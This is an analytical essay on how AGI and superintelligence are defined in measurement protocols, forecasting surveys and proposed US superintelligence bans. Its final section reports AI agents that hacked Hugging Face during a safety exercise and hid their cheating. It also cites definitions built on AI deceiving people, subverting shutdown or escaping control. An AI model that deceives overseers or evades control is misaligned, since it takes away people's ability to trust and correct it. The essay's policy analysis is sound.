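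The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes every length by no more than a fixed number of bits. Theorists often treat this change as unimportant, although ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Suppose another language makes the first environment in the table 5 bits long and the third 2 bits. Agent A's total falls to 0.15 and B's rises to 0.34, so B now counts as the more intelligent agent. The score therefore still requires a choice of weights, even though it doesn't require a comparison group.

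### Whom DeepMind would test

Burnell and colleagues, whose proposal for measuring progress towards AGI also comes from Google DeepMind, return to comparisons with people and describe how to make them. Their ten faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. The protocol has three stages:

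1. Researchers give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party audits the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the researchers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

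The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that result, because a practical sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

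The sample is drawn from adults in general, whereas the 2023 scale used skilled adults. This makes little difference for attention or reasoning, since every adult has these abilities to some degree. It matters more for memory, which in this framework includes specialist knowledge of medicine and law. Because fewer than one in a hundred adults in most countries are doctors, a system could reach the 99th percentile on medical knowledge and still score below a typical doctor.

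Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools built into it. Those tools can change what a test measures. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures how much the system remembers. The researchers think this problem needs to be handled separately for each test.

Many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, they announced a public contest to design evaluations for five of the abilities. Many of the good existing tests are public, so models may have trained on them.

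The choice between ordinary adults and experts comes up again in work on uneven profiles. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, accept either group as a baseline. They use averages over many people because single humans are uneven too. For each task they calculate

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the human scores. They then cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result does not dominate the profile.

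The paper's worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, which gives z = 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41 percent against a human average of 64.2 percent, which gives z = −1.02. The two z-scores compare the model with different kinds of people, because the paper treats the mathematics group as experts but not the puzzle group. If a sample of ordinary adults had taken the mathematics test, most would probably have scored close to zero, and the model's z-score would have reached the cap.

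A cap of 3 is enough to reveal weaknesses, but it removes the part of the scale where superintelligence would be. The best of 1,000 people and the best of eight billion are both expected to be above the cap, so a machine at either level would score 3. Both of DeepMind's 2026 methods also score people separately, so neither can be used to compare a machine with tens of thousands of experts working together.

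## Forecasters: how predicted dates move with the definition

Forecasters survey people about when AI will meet a stated criterion, so each definition gets its own predicted date. The median dates for the best-known criteria range from 2028 to 2098. Differences in definition explain only some of that spread, because the surveys also differ in their respondents, timing and question wording.

### The criteria and their dates

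Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two questions about AGI. The easier one is about "weakly general AI". An early version, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things, all "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". The system must pass a Turing test by convincing judges in a typed conversation that it is human. It must answer 90 percent of a set of questions that depend on common sense, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. It must also learn to explore every room of an old video game in less than 100 hours of play.

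The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, copied its criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and may send it images and audio. It must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car. These tasks have to be "completable by at least some humans", so the system is compared with anyone who can do the task rather than with a typical graduate. On 26 July 2026 the Metaculus medians were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. The harder question also changes the tests and requires a robot, so it is unclear how much of the four-year difference comes from the change in comparison group.

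In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports an April and May 2026 survey of experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Google DeepMind uses the same percentile for Expert AGI, but the Institute fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the threshold does not rise as people get better tools.

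AI Impacts asks researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counts as reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition does not specify which workers. Someone who pictures a typical worker is comparing machines with the median worker, while someone who pictures the best worker at each task is judging individual-outpacing, task by task. AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median date for HLMI was 2042.

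| Question | Comparison group | Breadth | Respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Typical college-educated person | Four tests | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | At least some humans | Four harder tests, one of them physical | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
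| AI Impacts, HLMI | "Human workers" | Every task | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations automatable | "Human workers" | Every occupation | Researchers in the same survey | 2098 |

### What the dates leave out

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is not the year by which its experts think AGI is as likely as not. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts then gave a year on the assumption that this happens, with a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying the two answers gives

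- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent

so the overall chance reaches 50 percent at around 2057. This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but the condition alone moves the date by about seven years.

The Institute also describes its criterion in two ways. A footnote to the same post defines it as the first year in which a commercial system "outperforms the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In a profession with 100,000 members, 10,000 people are above the 90th percentile, but only one of them is the top performer. A panelist using the footnote's definition would reasonably give a later date.

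Metaculus's predicted date for weakly general AI has moved later while AI has improved. In August 2025, the median on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the current version of the question, was April 2027, with a 25 percent chance of January 2026 or earlier. By July 2026, the median had moved 16 months later. This may be because Metaculus counts a system only after a direct demonstration or a confident public statement by its developers. A developer gains little by testing a new model on an old video game, so a system could have all four abilities for some time before anyone demonstrates them.

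The median forecast for the harder question has moved less. It was July 2032 in a copy of the page from February 2025, September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026, and October 2032 in July 2026.

The February 2025 copy also includes a forecast for superintelligence. The median Metaculus forecasts were October 2027 for weakly general AI, 42 months after that (April 2031) for the first superintelligent AI, and July 2032 for the first general AI system. This puts superintelligence more than a year before general AI. Different people may have answered each question, and medians do not add up exactly, but the order makes sense only if "superintelligent" was in some way the easier standard, perhaps because the general system has to build a model car.

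The other surveys also give an earlier date for a harder criterion. AI Impacts sets a stricter standard than the Forecasting Research Institute on almost every point. It counts every task, including physical ones, while the Institute excludes physical tasks and lets the system fail at a tenth of the rest. It requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the Institute allows them to cost five times as much. Yet the median date is 2042 for AI Impacts and 2050 for the Institute's experts. AI Impacts also asked its question 16 months earlier, and predicted dates of this kind have mostly been moving closer, so its survey would be expected to give the later date. Something other than the definitions must explain the gap.

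### The same question, different people

Predicted dates also depend on who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups were given the same criterion, so the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public comes entirely from differences between the respondents. On AGI, experts and superforecasters were only three years apart.

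Manifold's copy of the general AI question is a rougher test of the same thing. Its traders expected the system in 2036, about four years later than Metaculus forecasters using the same criteria. But Manifold shows an average and Metaculus a median, and a few traders who expect the system in the 2080s can make the average several years later without changing the median.

AI Impacts draws its respondents from researchers who have published at six leading AI venues. For the latest round it wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. If their staff share their executives' expectations of superintelligence within a few years, including more of them would give an earlier date.

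A group's median forecast can also move because different people answered, even if no one has changed their prediction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, therefore follows individual forecasters. Several researchers at the AI Futures Project, for example, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

Even with the same answers from the same people, the predicted date depends on how analysts calculate it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent to AI Impacts gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment. Suppose someone gives a 5 percent chance by 2035, 10 percent by 2045 and 30 percent by 2075. Their answers don't include a year for 50 percent, so that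 year depends on the shape of the curve the analyst chose. The method of combining curves also affects the date. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 95, 40 and 30 percent, the average is 55 percent and the median is 40, so the group's 50 percent date falls before 2045 using the average and after 2045 using the median.

### Every task or every occupation

In a second question, AI Impacts asks when all occupations will be fully automatable. The respondents and the calculation stay much the same, and only what machines must do changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They put a 50 percent chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and on every occupation being automatable by 2116. They put a 10 percent chance on these outcomes by 2027 and 2037, respectively.

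| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years | 3.7 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The difference in years between the two answers has almost halved, but their ratio has stayed close to four. The last column shows this ratio, which is the wait for every occupation divided by the wait for every task, both counted from the year of the survey. In December 2024, for instance, the waits were 74 years for every occupation and 18 years for every task.

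The order of the dates is stranger than the size of the gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. Write T(y) for the chance that machines can do every task by year y, and O(y) for the chance that they can do every occupation. Then

O(y) ≥ T(y)

in every year, and the 50 percent date for occupations cannot be later than the one for tasks. In all three surveys it was later, by at least half a century.

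*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, treats the 2098 estimate for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Companies and regulators can take decades to adopt technology that already works, so this would make 2098 reasonable. But AI Impacts asks when occupations will be "automatable", which depends on what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Some respondents may still have answered as if the question were about adoption.

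Forecasts may also depend on what each wording brings to mind. "Every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons, judges and plumbers, and of what could go wrong if a machine replaced them. A surgeon also has to decide which task comes next and answer for the result, but this makes the occupation more than a bundle of tasks only if "task" is read too narrowly to include such decisions. AI Impacts has noticed the discrepancy in each round, and wrote in a post on the 2023 results that the two questions "got very different answers". The researchers behind the latest round say the reason for such a large gap is unclear, though they think the definitions and the wording both contribute.

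The 56-year gap therefore shows how far an average forecast can move when the wording changes, even when it should logically stay the same or move the other way. It does not measure how long it will take to automate the last occupations after machines can do every task. The eight-year gap between AI Impacts' 2042 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is much smaller and could easily come from wording alone.

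In another survey, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about both AGI and superintelligence in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and superintelligence as one that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of fields. As expected, fewer respondents believed that superintelligence already exists (5.9 percent, or about 6 people) than believed that AGI does (22.3 percent, or about 23 people). Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that just over half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, compared with 69.6 percent for superintelligence. The sample is small, but raising the standard from a well-trained person to considerably better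 than the best experts cut the share who thought it had already been met by about three quarters.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach each of a series of milestones, so its forecasts show how much a single team's predicted dates change with the definition. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, which the project describes in its August 2026 update as an AI for which the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding".

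This test only compares losing the engineers with losing the AI, so an AI can pass it while the engineers are still useful. Suppose a company's engineers produce 100 units of software a year without AI, the AI produces 110 without them, and together they produce 200. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so the AI passes. But the company would keep both, so an outsider waiting for mass layoffs would not notice that the AI had reached the milestone.

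The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say SAR arrives roughly when a company would choose to "rely solely on automated AI researchers" over having a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. This definition compares AI with a team, and only in AI research, which is very close to what Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires.

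| Milestone | Comparison group | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading company's software engineers | Coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A team of the world's best AI researchers | AI research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Top experts | All white-collar work |
| ASI | The best humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

The Japanese technology editor Isshiki reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the representative dates in the Project's December 2025 model were May 2031 for the first milestone, the Automated Coder, and July 2034 for the last, ASI, a little over three years later.

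In November 2026 all of the team's forecasters wrote that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The forecasters' individual estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent. Extending the comparison from AI research to all white-collar work now changes the predicted date by months, whereas AI Impacts' respondents put decades between tasks and occupations.

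The reason is the team's theory of how AI progresses between the milestones. If two thresholds are a distance d apart and AI advances at speed v, the time between them is d / v. The definitions determine d, and forecasters estimate v. If a gap would take ten years at today's pace, a forecaster who expects an automated researcher to speed up AI research tenfold will predict that it takes one year instead. The choice of definition therefore changes predicted dates less for forecasters who expect an explosion than for those who expect steady progress.

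The team had many reasons for the November change, but the biggest single source of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As Lifland and colleagues summarise it, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Because the assessment covers only AI research, it is direct evidence about SAR, but it is relevant to law or medicine only if faster AI research soon leads to better systems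 in those fields.

Others use "superintelligence" for an earlier point in this series. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, and counts both SAR and TED-AI as forms of it. He writes that people typically mean AIs that can do "approximately all of the things better than you", so the comparison is with the reader. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 percent, which makes him less confident about that milestone than the AI Futures Project. He could seem more confident if the two forecasts were reported only as predictions of "superintelligence" and "an automated researcher".

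### Twice the gap

The last milestone, ASI, needs a margin as well as a comparison group. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, the system's lead over the best humans must be twice as large as their lead over the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 on some task and the best human 80, the gap is 30 points and the system needs

80 + 2 × (80 − 50) = 140

A system that scores 100 is well ahead of everyone alive and still 40 points short.

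Under the rule, the margin depends on how much professionals differ. If the median professional scores 78 and the best scores 80, a score of 84 is enough. In a field with a few outstanding people and many ordinary ones, the required score is very high. This seems sensible if the spread among people shows how much room there is to improve, but professionals may also score similarly because they all went through the same training.

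A more serious objection is that the rule needs a scale on which differences mean something. Many tests only put people in order. A score of 80 is better than 50, but nothing guarantees that the 30 points between them represent as much ability as the 30 points between 80 and 110. One can replace every score with its square or its logarithm without changing who beats whom, and the bar for ASI moves:

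| Scale | Median professional | Best human | Required for ASI | The same performance in original points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 50 | 80 | 140 | 140 |
| Squares of the points | 2,500 | 6,400 | 14,200 | About 119 |
| Logarithms of the points | 1.70 | 1.90 | 2.31 | About 205 |

A system with 130 original points is superintelligent only on the second scale. Definitions that depend only on whether a system is above the median or above the best person avoid this problem, because the order is the same on all three scales. Tests with a maximum score cause a further difficulty, because no system can score 140 on a test with a maximum of 100, however capable it is.

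One possible reply is to use only scales whose units have a fixed meaning. Chess ratings come close, because a lead of 400 points always corresponds to odds of about ten to one. The best human, rated 2,837, leads a professional rated 2,500 by 337 points and is expected to score about 7 points for every point the professional scores. The rule requires a system to lead the best human by twice as much, or 674 points. That corresponds to odds of about 48 to 1, the square of the best human's odds against the professional, and a match could test whether a system achieves them.

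Most cognitive tasks are not contests, but judges could compare pairs of legal briefs or research plans and calculate ratings from the results in the same way. This works as long as the judges can tell which of two answers is better. If both are beyond anything the judges could have produced, their verdicts get closer to guesses, and the ratings will understate the system's lead.

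## Bans on superintelligence: the 2025 statement and the bills in Congress

The definition of superintelligence in a law determines what companies may build. A lower threshold makes a ban stricter because more systems meet it. Campaigners and members of Congress have proposed bans with very different thresholds. The narrowest covers only machines that far outperform everyone at nearly everything, while the broadest covers machines that merely match people at many tasks.

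### The 2025 statement and "all humans"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a petition to halt the development of superintelligence. Its signatories include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The petition defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*).

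"All humans" can mean each person separately or everyone combined. A 200-kilogram motorcycle outweighs all of three people who weigh 60, 70 and 80 kilograms if they step on the scale one at a time. If they step on it together they weigh 210 kilograms, and the motorcycle is lighter. In the notation used earlier, with m for the margin that "significantly" requires, the AI must satisfy one of these on nearly every task:

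- each person: a(t) > maxᵢ hᵢ(t) + m
- everyone combined: a(t) > g(t) + m

They give different results for work like chip design, in which a team can do far more than its best member.

In September 2026, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Institute, asked CBS News to imagine an AI, or a "massive cluster of AIs", smarter than all eight billion people together. He said that it "would certainly count" as superintelligence. A system that outperforms everyone combined also outperforms each person, so his example meets both standards and doesn't settle which one the petition means. It also shows that he would count many AIs working together as one superintelligence.

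If "all humans" in a ban means everyone combined, a company could legally build a machine better than every individual scientist at every science. The company might then reach the combined standard without further research, by running more copies. In practice, the ban would limit only how many copies the company ran.

Like Good's definition, both meanings leave out a machine that is outstanding only at designing AI. A campaign to prevent an intelligence explosion would have to stop this machine too, even though it is not a superintelligence by the campaign's own definition.

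A paraphrase can easily drop the petition's qualifiers. CBS News opens its article by describing superintelligence as technology that could "outperform humans at every cognitive task". Because this description omits "significantly" and "all" before "humans", a reader could take it to mean a machine slightly better than the average person.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

A few weeks before the petition, on 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and would not ban anything for being superintelligent. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all" of these characteristics:

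- **Autonomy.** It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
- **Performance.** It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- **Self-modification.** It can "potentially" change or improve itself without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with grave and unprecedented risks for people.

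The performance requirement is only to match humans, and the bill does not specify which humans. If "human" means the median adult, the requirement is almost the same as Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI, which is median human level on most cognitive tasks. On that reading, a superintelligence in this bill is roughly an AGI that can also work alone for a long time and might change itself to escape control.

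The phrase "domains or tasks" makes the requirement easier to meet than either word alone would. Suppose there are 100 tasks in five domains, with 60 in language and 10 in each of the others. An AI that matches people on every language task and no others matches them on 60 percent of the tasks but only 20 percent of the domains. It still meets the requirement, because the "or" means that matching people on enough tasks is sufficient.

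Under the self-modification requirement, the AI need only "potentially" have the capacity, and the resulting changes need only be ones that "could plausibly" get around human control. A system that writes software well enough to work on its own successor might qualify. If the words about unprecedented risks are a separate condition, they would exclude most such systems, but they could instead be a comment on why the capacity matters.

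This vagueness would do little harm, because the bill's legal duties depend on computing power. They apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), superintelligent or not. These developers must take part in the program and hand over code, training data and other material on request. A developer that refuses, or releases a system without complying, must pay at least $1 million a day. The Department would use the definition of superintelligence only to know what to look out for. The program would help Congress judge whether systems could become superintelligent, and would propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation.

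### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a much stronger bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill uses that term for a particular kind of AI, whereas the White House uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. A system counts as artificial superintelligence under the bill if it passes either a performance test or a disempowerment test.

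The bill's performance test changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Stan (2026) paraphrases the bill's text as "most domains or tasks" in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

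Both changes narrow the ban. A system that only equals people no longer counts, and "most" suggests more than half, while "a broad range" could be much less. But neither version specifies whose performance is "human", and this matters more. Suppose a system is tested on 100 tasks, and "a broad range" means at least 30 of them:

| If "human" means | Tasks on which the system is better | A broad range? | Most? |
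|---|---|---|---|
| The median adult | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| The median professional in each field | 45 | Yes | No |
| The best individual at each task | 10 | No | No |

The sponsors have described their target in other ways too, some of them much narrower:

| Where | How capable the system is | How dangerous it is |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 3 September | "surpass human intelligence" | Could overthrow governments, or has abilities like subverting shutdown commands |
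| Sanders on X, 3 September | "smarter than any human" | Could operate "independently beyond our control" |
| Press release, 23 September | "exceeds" people "across most domains" | Could "destroy or disempower humanity" |
| Casar on air | No comparison | Beyond human ability "to control it or turn it off" |

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office issued the 3 September release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes the post on X, and Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* includes the broadcast remark.

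Sanders's post on X describes a system that is both smarter than any human and able to escape control. The bill would cover a system with either high performance or dangerous abilities. Its performance test could cover a machine that beats the median adult at 60 percent of tasks and always does what it is told, even though that machine is neither smarter than every human nor out of control. Someone who supports the ban because of the post may be picturing a far more powerful machine than the one the bill would prohibit.

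Vague wording is a more serious problem here than in the US Senate bill because of the penalties. A person who breaks the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the government dissolves it. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. An engineer who knows all of a model's test scores would still need to know which humans the law compares the model to.

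### Defining superintelligence by what it could do to people

The disempowerment test defines a system by the harm it could cause rather than by test scores, so it avoids the problem of choosing a comparison group. In Stan's paraphrase, it covers a system "able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The test suits systems with uneven abilities, because a machine that could seize power would count even if it were bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

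A system with the ability counts whether or not it wants power or disobeys anyone. This matches Casar's stated worry about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

Whether a system could disempower humanity depends partly on how well eight billion people, with their own computers and AI systems, could defend themselves. With better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, a system would need to be more capable to meet the definition. The outcome also depends on what the system has access to. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous with control of factories and laboratories, and the definition does not specify which situation to assume.

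The sponsors' release of 23 September also lowers the threshold by counting "overthrowing the federal government" as a way for AI to disempower humanity. Small groups of people have overthrown governments many times, so a system might be able to do this with no more skill than a capable group of conspirators. Read literally, the disempowerment test could apply to a system that is not superhuman at anything.

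Regulators could not test for the ability directly, since only the disaster would be conclusive evidence, so they would have to infer it from narrower abilities. The bill lists some of these as "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

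Accounts of the bill differ on what happens to a system with these characteristics. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems. Stan, going by the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because some current systems already deceive people. Axios reports that when more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026, they tried to hide their cheating. Regulators would monitor such agents if the bill treats deception only as a warning sign, but the agents would be illegal at once if the bill bans it.

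### Three systems under each definition

Three systems show how much the wording matters. The first is a protein-folding program like AlphaFold, which is superhuman at a single task. The second is a frontier model, one of the most capable general models on sale in late 2026, which is better at some tasks than others. The third is a hypothetical "universal expert" that performs at the 90th percentile of professionals in every field but never beats the best of them.

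| Definition | Protein-folding program | Frontier model | Universal expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 petition, each person | No | No | No |
| 2025 petition, everyone combined | No | No | No, though many copies together might |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Disputed | Yes, if it can also work alone and modify itself |
| Ban Act, performance test in the early summary | No | Probably | Yes |
| Ban Act, performance test as introduced | No | Disputed | Yes, unless "human" means the best person |
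| Ban Act, disempowerment test | No | Probably not | Unclear |

No row covers the protein-folding program, because each performance test requires breadth and the program cannot plan anything. Shorter descriptions of the tests can leave out the breadth requirement. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says the performance test covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Taken literally, that would include AlphaFold and every good chess program. The list of precursors might also cover AlphaFold if its predictions helped someone design a biological weapon.

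The frontier model is the hardest to place because experts disagree about how capable such models are. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that current systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's newest model could qualify as AGI. If he is right and AGI means roughly human ability on most tasks, the model meets the early summary's "match or exceed" standard and would need to be only slightly better to meet the "exceeds" standard. If Mitchell is right, the model may meet neither, though the early summary probably still covers it, because a model can match ordinary adults on a broad range of written tasks and be far from human level in general.

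The petition and the bills differ most clearly on the universal expert. In every field, at least one person beats it, so it does not meet the petition's standard of significantly outperforming "all humans". But it is far better than the median adult at law, medicine and engineering, and better than most lawyers, doctors and engineers. The performance test would therefore ban it permanently, unless a court decided that "human" means the best human. Whether it could disempower humanity would depend mostly on how many copies were running and what they controlled.

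### The pause and its computing threshold

Besides the permanent ban, the Sanders–Casar bill would immediately pause the development of advanced AI. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the Department.

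Before training starts, a company can check whether a model will cross a computing threshold, without comparing the model with people. Suppose the company has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ a second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations after a million seconds, or about 12 days, and 10²⁶ after about 116 days.

Such a threshold is weak because the ability that a given number of operations can produce changes over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers could reproduce a model that took 10²⁶ operations with 10²⁵ about two years later, and with fewer after that. The pause would then miss new systems as capable as those it covers today. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of advanced AI, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution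 of Congress approving it became law.

A threshold also treats systems of very different ability alike. The pause would cover a failed training run of 10²⁵ operations but not a universal expert trained with 10²⁴, although the permanent ban might still cover the expert.

### How broad a ban should be

The argument for a broad definition is that a ban has to take effect before anyone builds a superintelligence, because it may be impossible to enforce afterwards. Developers also cannot predict exactly how capable their next model will be. Sanders called it "fairly insane" that the industry does not know where AI may go next. Suppose systems become uncontrollable at 100 points on some scale, each model can be up to 20 points better than the last, and tests can understate a model's ability by up to 10 points. A model that tests at 70 may really be at 80, and its successor could reach 100, so the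 law would have to stop development at a test score of 70.

On this view, a performance test that covers human-level AI is a safety margin. The clause covering systems that someone could "easily" modify has a similar purpose. Without it, a company could train a model, leave out one component that would take it over the threshold, and add that component later.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, makes a related argument about timing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises that bill for requiring developers to disclose information about a system before they release it, but argues that this is too late because a superintelligence would threaten everyone even if its developer never released it. MIRI wants disclosure before a company trains a system or uses it internally. The bill defines "deploy" as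 giving access to people outside the developer's custody. It lets the Secretary request information from a company that has started training an advanced system, but doesn't explicitly require companies to report a training run in advance.

The main argument against a broad definition is that it may cover products people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' statements give this some support. In their September release, they warn that existing models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI, and Casar promises an immediate halt to AI that can develop biochemical weapons or take over from humans in developing new AI. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar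 Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he also described recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input, as a target of the bill.

Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has spoken of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. This is a good answer to the charge that the bill would stop all AI, but it does not address a general model that exceeds people in most domains, which would still be permanently banned after the pause ended. The new Department could not grant the model a charter, however safe it proved, and would have to supervise its destruction. The ban would also cover a universal expert, even though one might be very useful in medicine.

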